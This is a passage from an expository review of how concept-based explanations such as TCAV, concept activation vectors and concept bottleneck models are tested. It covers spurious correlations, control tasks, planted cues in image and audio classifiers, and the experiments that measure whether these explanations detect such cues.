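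A probe for horses can also pick up grass if the two appear together in its training images. Suppose three activations respond to a horse's body, grass and asphalt, in that order. The training set has one image of a horse on a pasture, (1, 1, 0), and one of an empty street, (0, 0, 1). The direction (1, 0, 0), which uses only the body activation, separates the two images with a cut-off of 0.5, and so does (0, 1, 0), which uses only the grass activation. The direction that leaves the widest gap between the images is their difference, (1, 1, −1), which gives grass as much weight as the horse's body.

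The training data don't favour the first direction over the others, so the result depends on the fitting method. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used logistic regression without a penalty on the weights. When the examples are perfectly separable, this method has no best solution, because doubling all the weights always lowers the error. The weights therefore grow without limit, in a direction that depends on the optimisation algorithm. Plain stochastic gradient descent tends towards the direction with the widest gap between the classes, while Adam, another common algorithm, gives noticeably different weights on the same data. Adding images of horses away from grass to the training data would help, but adding more images of horses on pastures would not.

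### Cosines of 0.62 and 0.44

The normal and false-positive CAVs for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report 0.44 for the normal CAVs of "sink" and "toilet", two objects found in the same room. They conclude that a significant portion of the normal probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations.

The comparison makes that conclusion look stronger than it is. The paper's appendix reports higher values for other pairs of concepts, including 0.54 for "countertop" and "toilet" and 0.50 for "towel" and "toilet". The procedure also makes the two CAVs more similar, because the false positives are selected for scoring high on the normal probe. A direction that separates them from ordinary negatives will therefore tend to resemble the normal CAV.

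The two probes also share their 50 negatives, which can raise the cosine between their CAVs. Suppose that the horse images, the false positives and the negatives were three random samples from the same population, with averages *a*, *b* and *c*, and that the CAVs were the differences *a* − *c* and *b* − *c*. In a space with this many dimensions, the chance errors in the averages are nearly at right angles to each other, so the two differences have only *c* in common, and their cosine would be about 0.5. Real horse images differ from the negatives by more than chance, so this example overstates the effect of sharing negatives, but 0.62 is still hard to interpret without a better baseline, such as the cosine between two normal probes for the same concept that were fitted on separate images.

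Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also removed the shared part. They scaled both CAVs to length 1 and subtracted the normal CAV's projection onto the false-positive CAV from the normal CAV: v_clf − (v_fp · v_clf) v_fp. They then started from noise and adjusted the pixels to generate images that strongly activate each direction. The images for the normal "car" CAV contained what looked like vegetation and pieces of road, which were much less prominent after the subtraction. This suggests that the car probe had learned to respond to roads. They did not report the accuracy of the remaining direction, which would have shown how much of the probe's performance depended on the shared part.

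### Three measures to set beside accuracy

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures of concept alignment, each of which asks something that normal accuracy does not.

The most direct measure is what they call hard accuracy. They cut the object out of its test image along the outline in Broden, paste it onto a random image without the concept, and compute the share of correct predictions as before. For example, a horse probe that depends on pasture should fail on a horse pasted into a kitchen.

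The segmentation score measures where in the picture the evidence for the concept comes from. A linear probe's output is a sum, so one can split it by position. For the position in row *h* and column *w*, the contribution is

φ(h,w) = b/(HW) + Σ_c v(c,h,w) · z(c,h,w),

where *z* is the activation of feature map *c* at that position, *v* is its weight, *b* is the probe's constant and *HW* is the number of positions, here 49. The score is the share of the positive contributions that fall inside the object's outline, averaged over images:

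S = (sum of positive φ inside the outline) / (sum of all positive φ).

If a car contributes 3, the road 5, a tree 2 and the sky −2, the score is 3 / (3 + 5 + 2), or 0.3.

If contributions were spread evenly across the picture, the score would equal the share of the picture that the object fills. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues do not report that share, so it is unclear whether a score of 0.16 shows any localisation. Each position in a late layer also responds to a large area of the picture, so a contribution from inside the object's outline can still reflect the surroundings.

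The third measure, augmentation robustness, looks at changes that leave the concept intact, such as flipping the image, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. If such a change shifts the activations by Δz, the robustness of a CAV *v* of length 1 is

R = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖.

The fraction is the absolute cosine between the CAV and the shift. R is 1 if the shift is perpendicular to the CAV, which leaves the probe's output unchanged, and 0 if the shift is parallel to the CAV.

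A low robustness score can reveal a bad probe, but a score close to 1 does not show that a probe is good. A random direction among 100,000 activations has an average absolute cosine of about 0.0025 with any given shift, so it would score 0.997 while representing nothing. Normal probes scored 0.989 for flipping and 0.938 for new backgrounds. The score for new backgrounds corresponds to an average cosine of 0.062, about 25 times that of a random direction, so replacing the background moves the activations much further along the CAV than along a random direction.

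### Probes that use outlines and ignore position

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then used these measures to compare ways of fitting a probe. Pattern CAVs are the differences in average activations introduced earlier. Segmentation CAVs are fitted to the objects' outlines, so that the contributions φ are high at positions inside the outline and low elsewhere. A mixed CAV is the average of a normal CAV and a segmentation CAV.

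Each type also has a translation-invariant version, which gives a feature map the same weight at all 49 positions. This is equivalent to summing each map before fitting, and it cuts the number of weights from about 100,000 to 2,048. A normal probe can give wheels one weight in the lower left of the picture and another in the lower right, even though the label "car" doesn't depend on position. The extra weights mainly give the probe more ways to fit chance patterns in the training images. For example, normal probes for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the picture, possibly to detect sky, and translation-invariant ones did so much less.

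These are the averages of five repetitions with 50 positive and 50 negative training images:

| Probe | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with swapped backgrounds | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Pattern | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Mixed | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
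| Normal, translation-invariant | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Pattern, translation-invariant | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Mixed, translation-invariant | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 | 0.968 |
| Segmentation, translation-invariant | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |

The normal probe's accuracy of 0.829 is a little higher than the 81% in the false-positive experiment, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues do not explain the difference. With swapped backgrounds, its accuracy falls to 0.551, barely better than guessing. The translation-invariant segmentation probe does best on swapped backgrounds, at 0.607, but its normal accuracy is only 0.728. An analyst would therefore rank the two probes differently depending on the test, and neither probe reliably finds objects in unfamiliar surroundings.

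Ignoring position helps in every comparison but one and does not reduce accuracy. The exception is the segmentation score of the segmentation probes, where the position-sensitive version is slightly ahead, perhaps partly because it learns where objects usually are. CAVs for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.336 in the position-sensitive version and 0.055 in the translation-invariant version, so the position-sensitive CAVs share a component that is not specific to any concept.

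Training probes on object outlines also biases them. The normal "car" probes responded to wheels and road, while the segmentation probes favoured shiny metal, which covers more of the car. Wheels are arguably better evidence for a car, but they occupy few positions, so they do little to help a probe mark the whole outline.

Pattern CAVs did well with very few images and then stopped improving, while the accuracy of the normal and segmentation probes kept rising with more data. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the average still mostly reflects grass, however informative the hundredth horse is. A fitted boundary can shift to account for that horse.

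### How much of the fall comes from the pasted pictures

Cutting out a horse and pasting it into a kitchen changes the background, but it may also make the horse's edges, lighting and size look wrong. The network's activations may be unlike any that the probe was fitted on. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues treat the composites as rare but plausible examples and describe no control for these side effects.

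In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) had built such a control for ordinary classifiers. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and pasted each object onto a background from either another picture of the same class or a picture of a random class. Both kinds of composite have cut-out edges, so the difference in accuracy between them isolates the effect of a misleading background. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 96.2% of the original pictures, 82.3% of the composites with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% of those with random-class backgrounds. Same-class backgrounds, which are not misleading, therefore accounted for 13.9 of the 19.9 points lost.

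Swapping backgrounds lowered the normal probes' accuracy by 27.8 points. If the proportions were the same as for the classifier, about 19 of those points would come from the pasting and 8 from the background, but they may differ because a probe fitted on 100 images may depend on backgrounds more than a classifier trained on over a million. The 13.9-point drop with same-class backgrounds is also not purely due to the edges left by pasting, since the new background lacks details of the original scene that may have helped. Still, that drop is large enough that the probes' fall to 0.551 cannot be attributed to reliance on the background alone. The corresponding control for probes would paste each horse onto a picture from which another horse had been removed.

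There is good evidence that part of the effect is real. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds that ranged from closely related to unrelated, using the same pasting procedure throughout. They tested 35 models, including ResNet50, on about 954,000 composites. Every model was less accurate on the least related backgrounds than on the most related ones, by 9 to 19 points and by 14.5 on average. After they adjusted for the object's size and position and for the difficulty of each background and cut-out, the drop was 9.9 points. Also adjusting for contrast at the pasted edges hardly changed the trend. But on 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to rise as the object and background became less related.

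Another difficulty is that accuracy depends on the cut-off. Suppose that a horse adds 1 to a probe's output and a pasture adds 2, with the cut-off at 1.5. A horse on a pasture scores 3 and an empty street 0, so the probe gets both right. A horse pasted into the street scores only 1, so the probe rejects it. If the test images were all streets, half of them with a pasted horse, accuracy would be 50%, even though every street scores higher with a horse than without one. The AUC would be 100%, because it depends only on the ranking.

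Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues do not say how they handled the negative test images, which have no object to cut out, and this also affects how to interpret the result. If these images were unchanged and the normal probe still classified 83% of them correctly, an accuracy of 0.551 means that it detected the concept in only about 27% of the images with pasted objects. That would fit a general drop in scores, whether from missing backgrounds or from strange-looking composites. The comparisons between probe types are more reliable than the size of the drop in accuracy, because all the types were tested on the same kind of composite.

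### Dog directions that still favour dogs

The TCAV scores from the same paper are evidence against dismissing these probes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that dog breeds scored about 0.7 with the "dog" CAV from every type of probe, while most other ImageNet classes stayed near 0.5. Over a hundred breeds would be unlikely to stand out if the CAVs had captured only lawns and living rooms.

They conclude that all the methods capture the concept to a non-trivial degree. However, the result covers a single concept and depends on the layer. Primates also had raised scores, which suggests that the direction partly represents animals in general. This effect was smaller with the translation-invariant CAVs. It would have been useful to test the false-positive CAV for "dog" as well. If a direction learned from cats and horses also raised the scores of the dog breeds, the rise would be weak evidence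 that a probe had learned dogs in particular.

A concept activation vector (CAV) can encode both a concept and features that often occur with it. Such a vector may affect the scores of the expected classes but fail on data where those features no longer accompany the concept. A TCAV score counts only the signs of the directional derivatives, so it does not show how much of the vector reflects the concept rather than the other features.

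### Control tasks and selectivity

Language researchers had met a related problem earlier. A probe that predicts whether a word is a noun or a verb may read the answer from the activations, or it may recognise the word and recall its usual label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the second ability. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 parts of speech. If "dog" happened to get "adverb", it was an adverb in every sentence. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They defined

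selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On activations from ELMo, a language network, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones right, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe got 97.3% of the real labels right but also 92.8% of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could do nearly as well on labels that ELMo does not encode. When Hewitt and Liang shrank the second probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, it still got 97.2% of the real labels right, and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

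Selectivity also reversed a comparison between ELMo's layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). It may have been more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the reasoning behind this. In their view, probing estimates how much information the activations carry about a label, I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R). Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. Any probe's error gives an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, so the most accurate probe gives the tightest estimate, however complicated it is. They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, which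 is part of knowing a language, and noted that a lookup table solves the control task for every word in the training data.

Pimentel and colleagues accept an awkward consequence of their argument. If every sentence produces distinct activations, the activations carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, and a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the network. A network can still change how easily that information can be extracted, but they offer no measure of this. Concept explanations still have a practical reason to use linear probes, because TCAV needs a single direction and a more complicated probe does not supply one.

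Ranking probes by selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that gives a language model a learned prompt. It reached 74.5% on the control task, 19.8 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison. Another test in the same paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper's explanation is that activations may help with the control task even when its labels are random. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations. This measure penalizes a probe's complexity and removes the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

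None of this would show that the horse probe detects grass. Selectivity measures memorisation, and a probe that detects grass has not memorised anything, so it can still have high selectivity. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property. If each Broden image had its own random label, no probe could do better than 50% on new images, so average selectivity would be a respectable 31 points for the normal probes and 24 for the false-positive probes.

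A control can test whether a probe relies only on a known correlate of the concept. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a language model's written reasoning lead to success when copied into another run. Early states lead to success more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the success labels only among states at the same position, so a probe trained on them can learn only which positions do well. The real probes outperform this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

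The same design would work for images. An analyst could shuffle the "horse" labels separately among pictures with grass and pictures without it. A probe that detects horses would then do better than a control trained on the shuffled labels, but a probe that relies only on grass would not. Broden already labels grass, so the test would not require composite images, but it would need enough pictures of horses off grass and of grass without horses.

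## Classifiers trained to rely on a planted caption, tag or blur

Shuffling labels among pictures with grass tests a probe only against a correlate that the analyst has already thought of, and it doesn't show whether the classifier uses the concept. To check an explanation, a tester needs a classifier that is known to depend on a particular cue. The tester can create one by adding an artificial cue, such as a printed word, to the training pictures of one class and then training a network on them. Accuracy on altered pictures shows whether the network depends on the cue. If it does, a correct explanation has to include the cue.

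### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues ran such a test in the paper that introduced TCAV. They wrote captions at the bottom of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and a noise setting p controlled how often the caption was wrong. At p = 0, every cab picture was captioned "cab". At p = 0.3, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word instead, such as "rabbit". They trained four networks, each on pictures with a different p.

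With p = 0, a network can classify the training pictures by the caption, the object or both, and its accuracy on similar pictures doesn't show which it uses. Kim and colleagues therefore measured its accuracy on pictures without captions, which should be high only if the network relies on the object. For TCAV, they fitted one CAV to pictures of the class and another to captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels.

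The two measurements agreed. For cabs, accuracy without captions was high, and both measurements indicated that the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption at every noise level. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture both rose with the noise. Task accuracy on altered data validates the explanation here because it involves no CAV and could have contradicted the TCAV scores. The evidence is modest, though, because Kim and colleagues describe results for two classes and four networks and give no figure for how closely the measurements agree.

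Removing the captions is also an incomplete test of what the network relies on, and the researchers call its result only an approximation of the truth. Suppose the object adds 2 to the score for its own class, and the caption adds 3 to the score for the class it names. Without captions, every cab scores 2 for "cab" and 0 for the other classes, so accuracy is 100% and the network seems to rely on the picture. But a cab with the caption "cucumber" scores 3 for "cucumber" and 2 for "cab". The caption decides the outcome whenever the two conflict, and only pictures with wrong captions would show this.

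Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could get the same information from saliency maps, which are heat maps of influential pixels. Fifty Mechanical Turk workers each did six tasks, covering three classes and two kinds of map, for one network trained with captions that were either always right or always random. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their maps and rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on 10-point scales. They identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. For cabs and the network trained with correct captions, they rated the caption as more important, although the network relied more on the picture.

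The participants did not see any TCAV scores, so the study shows that the maps failed, but not that people would have done better with concepts. Kim and colleagues also knew to test a caption concept because they had written the captions themselves.

### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

*Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the analyst does not know about the cue. In its example, an engineer receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that the network relies on a tag that a hospital puts on its images.

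They built such networks for three tasks. The first sorts X-rays of children's hands into five age groups, from infancy to after puberty, and has 12,282 training images. The second grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4 and has 5,778 training images. The third distinguishes ten breeds of dog. For each task, they planted a cue in only one class, such as "pre-puberty" for the hands. The cue was a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blur over the background. They trained both a ResNet-50 and a smaller network, with five random starts for each condition.

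A network may fail to pick up a planted cue, so Adebayo and colleagues checked each one with a spurious score. For a network *f*, a cue *c* and the class *j* that the cue accompanies in training, the score is

SC = P( f(x with c added) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j ).

To estimate it, one can add the cue to images that lack it and that the network does not assign to class *j*, then measure the fraction the network now assigns to *j*. If adding the tag changes the prediction to "pre-puberty" for 900 of 1,000 such hand images, the score is 0.90. This test also addresses the weakness of removing captions, because the cue is added to pictures of other classes, where the object and the cue conflict.

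Adebayo and colleagues call a network "spurious" if its score is above 0.85 for one of the cues, and "normal" if its score is below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. A network with a score of 0.5 is neither, so the experiments don't cover partial reliance, which might be harder to detect. A "normal" network may also still depend on some other cue that nobody planted.

### Three measures and a test for concept rankings

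With two kinds of network and two kinds of input, Adebayo and colleagues defined three measures of how well an explanation method works:

| Measure | Explanation | Compared with | What high similarity means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection (K-SSD) | Spurious network, inputs with the cue | The correct explanation, which contains only the cue | The method finds a cue that the analyst suspects |
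| Cause for concern (CCM) | Spurious network, inputs without the cue | Normal network, inputs without the cue | Nothing alerts an analyst who has no such suspicion |
| False alarm (FAM) | Normal network, inputs with the cue | Spurious network, inputs with the cue | The analyst may wrongly suspect the normal network |

For heat maps, the similarity measure was a standard index that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. On hand X-rays with the tag, four heat-map methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against the correct explanation. But the maps for normal networks, which ignore the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same explanation. An analyst who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily suspect a normal network of relying on it. For the blur, similarity to the correct explanation fell to between 0.13 and 0.21.

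A TCAV explanation is a set of concept scores rather than an image, so it needs a different comparison. For the hand X-rays, the concepts were six regions that a radiologist inspects: three rows of finger joints, the wrist, and the two forearm bones (the radius and ulna). A radiologist marked these regions, and Adebayo and colleagues used 325 images for each concept. They fitted each CAV 100 times and compared the concept rankings with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

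This test checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. For every value *t*, it compares the share of each set that is at or below *t*, and it uses the largest gap between the two shares. Suppose the tag ranks first or second in 90 of 100 runs for one network and in 30 of 100 runs for another. The largest gap is then at least 0.60. With 100 runs per network, a gap above about 0.19 is significant at the 5% level that Adebayo and colleagues used, so the rankings differ significantly. If the counts were 55 and 45 and no other gap were larger, the gap would be 0.10, which is not significant.

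### What TCAV detected

When the planted cue was among the tested concepts, TCAV detected the spurious networks' reliance on the tag and the stripes but missed their reliance on the blur. When only ordinary concepts were tested, such as the wrist and the finger joints, TCAV found no difference between spurious and normal networks for any cue. The concept tests therefore helped only when the cue was visible and the tester already suspected it.

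The statistics behind this are looser than the conclusion suggests. A test that finds no difference does not show that there is none, and with 100 runs on each side it would usually miss small gaps. The definitions also fit heat maps better than concept rankings. K-SSD measures similarity to the correct explanation, so a significant difference should count as a failure, but Adebayo and colleagues count it as a success for the tag and the stripes. This makes sense if they compared the rankings of a spurious and a normal network with the cue on the list. (One sentence of the paper describes this success as applying to unknown cues, which contradicts the rest and must be a slip.)

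The false-alarm result has the same problem. The test showed no significant difference, which by the definition would mean that normal networks look like spurious ones. Adebayo and colleagues conclude the opposite, partly from comparing average scores, and say TCAV is less prone to false alarms than heat maps. That may be true, but it is the least well supported of their TCAV results.

The failure on the blur is puzzling, since a spurious score above 0.85 shows that the networks respond strongly to it. The fitted CAV may be at fault. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) used planted cues to measure how far a CAV is from the true direction. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin-lesion dataset and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. They also generated artificial birds in which a single body part, such as the beak, defined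 each class. Because the tester controls the cue, they can produce the same picture with and without it. The change in activations between the two versions is the true direction for that picture.

In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image network, the difference in average activations was closer to the true direction than the usual fitted CAV. But the fitted CAV was better at separating pictures with the cue from those without it, so an analyst who chose between the two by probe accuracy would pick the worse direction. Brightness, like blur, affects large areas of the picture, so a CAV from average activations might have done better on the blur too.

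Such data favour the difference in averages, though. If the two sets contain the same pictures with and without the cue, this difference is exactly the average of the true directions, so the method was almost bound to do well. It had no such advantage in the comparison by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues for natural concepts, which occur alongside other concepts.

### Why a missing concept leaves no trace

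Even a perfect CAV would not reveal a classifier's reliance on a tag if it represented a different concept. TCAV tests each concept separately, and the analyst chooses which ones. Suppose a hand classifier has two activations, z1 for the finger joints and z2 for the tag. The score for "pre-puberty" is 2·z1 in a normal network and z1 + 5·z2 in a spurious one. If the analyst tests only "finger joints", with the CAV (1, 0), the derivatives are 2 and 1. Both are positive, so both networks get a TCAV score of 1.0.

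Adding "tag" to the list, with the CAV (0, 1), distinguishes the spurious network from the normal one. The derivative is 5 for the spurious network, which gives a TCAV score of 1.0. It is 0 for the normal network, so the score changes from run to run. The first list did not reveal this difference because none of its concepts pointed towards the tag.

A cue can also leave the TCAV scores of the other concepts unchanged. Suppose that the examples of finger joints often include the tag, so that their CAV is (0.8, 0.6). The derivatives are then 1.6 for the normal network and 0.8 + 3 = 3.8 for the spurious one. The tag has more than doubled the derivative, but both TCAV scores are still 1.0. TCAV scores also do not have to add up to the network's output. If they did, the analyst could tell from a large remainder that something was missing.

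A longer list is more likely to include the cue, but may rank it below spurious concepts. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026), a study of classifiers for microscope slides of tissue, simulates one true concept with a varying number of spurious ones and measures the true concept's reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and so on. If the concept detector separates examples of the true concept from others with an AUC of 0.75 and also picks up at least 15 spurious concepts, the average reciprocal rank is 0.3 or less, so the true concept is on the list but usually not first.

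### Two hundred people decide whether to deploy a dog classifier

A test that compares rankings might detect more or less than people would. Adebayo and colleagues therefore recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants judged dog classifiers using a heat map, TCAV scores, or the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. In a control condition, they saw only the predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only one of the two groups knew that the classifier might rely on spurious cues.

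These are the median ratings. An asterisk marks the conditions that Adebayo and colleagues report as statistically significant.

| Participants saw | Normal, not warned | Normal, warned | Spurious, not warned | Spurious, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training pictures | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

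The median fell below the midpoint of the scale only for people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores for a spurious classifier. This matches the statistical tests, in which TCAV worked for visible cues that the analyst already suspected. Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject a spurious classifier.

The explanations did give some help to people without a warning, however. With TCAV scores or heat maps, their median rating was 4 for normal classifiers and 3 for spurious ones, while in the control condition it was 4 for both. The paper does not specify whether the TCAV charts for this group included the planted cue. If they did, the charts showed them the cue, and these participants were not really in the position of the engineer with the knee X-rays. Small differences between medians may also be noise. In the control condition, for instance, people with a warning rated the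 spurious classifier higher than the normal one.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that this study's measures use different units for different kinds of explanation and have no clear zero point. To demonstrate this, they computed K-SSD for artificial heat maps. Perfect maps scored 1.000, but maps of pure noise still scored 0.965.

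Their alternative replaces the person with a second classifier, which predicts from one explanation whether the network being explained is spurious. They use the following procedure for each cue.

1. Train 100 spurious and 100 normal networks from different random starts.
2. Produce explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train the second classifier to tell the two kinds apart.
3. Produce explanations from the other 30 networks of each kind, on images that the second classifier has not seen.
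4. Report its accuracy on these as the Explainer Divergence Score. If the explanations contain no usable information, the score is 0.5.

The score has a basis in information theory. If the second classifier were ideal, its average error in bits would be 1 − D, where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of spurious and normal networks. D is 0 if the two sets of explanations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fell too far short of this ideal for their average error to give a good estimate of D, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead.

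The tests used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the cue. Heat maps scored between 0.72 and 1.00, and influential training examples scored between 0.68 and 0.89. Concept extraction usually scored lowest, between 0.57 and 0.74. It was done with a method called CME, which predicts concept values from the activations, much as a probe does. Unlike TCAV, CME doesn't measure the concepts' effect on the output.

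Some of the gap is unavoidable. Suppose the concept list includes the cue, and spurious networks always detect it while normal networks never do. The second classifier is then always right on images with the cue. On images without it, the two kinds of network give identical concept values, so the classifier's accuracy is 50%, the same as chance. If half the images contain the cue, overall accuracy is (100% + 50%) / 2 = 75%, which is what Cardozo and colleagues measured for an artificial explainer of this kind.

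More surprisingly, CME scored between 0.56 and 0.65 on images without the cue from classes unrelated to it. By the reasoning above, these scores should be 0.5. Learning the cue seems to have slightly changed how the networks represent ordinary concepts. Adebayo and colleagues looked for this kind of trace in their TCAV rankings and did not find it. Here, the trace was also present in heat maps where a human reader would see no obvious sign of it.

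The reply shows that an explanation can contain information about a cue even if neither people nor a comparison of rankings can find it, but not that anyone can detect an unknown cue. The second classifier learned from 140 networks labelled by whether they relied on that same cue, while the engineer with the knee X-rays has one network and no labels. Training the second classifier on networks whose cue is a square and testing it on networks whose cue is a stripe would match her situation more closely. The networks that relied on the cue also had different training images from those that did not, so the second classifier may have detected the effects of those images rather than reliance on the cue. Networks that were trained with the cue but did not come to rely on it would be a good control.

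### Methods that find concepts without labels

Another way to deal with a missing concept is to have a program propose the list of concepts. ACE, an early method of this kind, cuts pictures into segments, groups similar segments, and treats each group as a concept for TCAV. It can find a cue only if segmentation isolates it. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step on their pictures, it separated the tag in only 25% of them and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

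A newer approach learns its concepts from whole pictures. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, describe a method called DictXAI, which represents each picture **x** as a weighted sum of a few elements from a large dictionary. It chooses the weights α to minimise

½‖Σ αⱼdⱼ − x‖² + λ Σ|αⱼ|,

where the dⱼ are the dictionary elements. The first term penalises differences from the original picture, and the second drives most weights to zero. The method then divides the classifier's output among the elements, with an extra element for whatever the dictionary cannot express. These shares add up to the output, so a large share for the extra element could give the warning that TCAV cannot.

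To test a method for removing planted cues from training pictures, Schnake and colleagues put a horizontal stripe, a dotted line or a small signature on every handwritten 6 in a set of digits. They learned a dictionary from these pictures without any concept labels, removed the elements that overlapped most with the cue, and trained a new network on the cleaned pictures. On test pictures in which the cue appeared equally often with every digit, the new network's accuracy was at most 0.7 percentage points below that of a network trained without the cue. For the signature, removing 1.0% of the elements was enough.

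The dictionary isolated the cues well. But Schnake and colleagues used a mask marking the cue's location, as a stand-in for human oversight, to choose which elements to remove. The experiment therefore does not test whether a person who did not know about the cue would have picked it out of several hundred elements.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, come closer to testing this by using sounds that occur together in real recordings, such as applause and laughter. For each of five sounds, they trained one network on clips in which the target sound always had its companion, and another on clips without the companion. They then tested the first network on clips with and without the companion. Each recall figure below is the mean of the recall for the target sound and the recall for all other clips.

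| Target and companion | Recall with companion | Recall without companion | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | laughter, applause |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | speaking, water splashing |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

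Recall dropped significantly for every pair except dog and clock, so four networks had learned to rely on the companion. As in the caption experiment, task accuracy on altered data is the standard of comparison.

To find the concepts, Bolaños and colleagues masked short stretches of each clip to see which ones affected the output, and kept the most important tenth. Six audio-language models described what remained, and a language model condensed the descriptions of 30 clips into five concepts per class. A concept counted only if at least three of the six models had produced it. This procedure named the companion in three of the four cases where the network relied on it. For birds and wind it found only "continuous sound", which would at least prompt someone to listen to the clips. It also found some wrong concepts, such as "explosion" in the network trained on applause without laughter.

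Bolaños and colleagues also note that the companions never appeared as concepts for the networks trained without them. They seem to have explained those networks with clips that also lacked the companion, and if so, this is weak evidence against false alarms. The dog network is a better control, because its clips contained clocks and the method correctly left them out, but it is only one case. Explaining the other applause network with clips that contain laughter would directly test for false alarms.

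Discovering a possible cue also leaves open whether the network relies on it. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) first looks for attributes that change the probability of a label in the training data, then tests causally which of them the trained classifier uses. Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score could serve as this second step for images. Once someone has named a possible cue, the analyst can add it to ordinary images and count how many predictions change, without needing a CAV.

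A cue pasted onto a picture is easier to test than most concepts. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, note that earlier tests with known answers relied on artificial signals. The team instead trained 16 control classifiers to detect specific features of skin lesions, such as a pigment network, while matching the training images on the other features. TCAV identified the right feature reliably enough to pass for only 11 of the 16, even though that feature was always among the candidates.

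## Bird classifiers that predict concepts before species

TCAV and the other methods described so far look for concepts in a classifier that has already been trained. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) instead predicts a fixed list of concepts, such as "black wing" and "hooked bill", and then predicts the class from those predictions alone. An explanation that cites these concepts can still be wrong, because the number called "hooked bill" may depend on something other than the bill.

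Much of the research on these models uses CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, found it in 72 of the 123 papers they reviewed.

### Two predictors and three ways to train them

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A concept predictor, usually an image network, takes a photograph and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each concept. A label predictor, often a single linear layer, then predicts the species from those scores.

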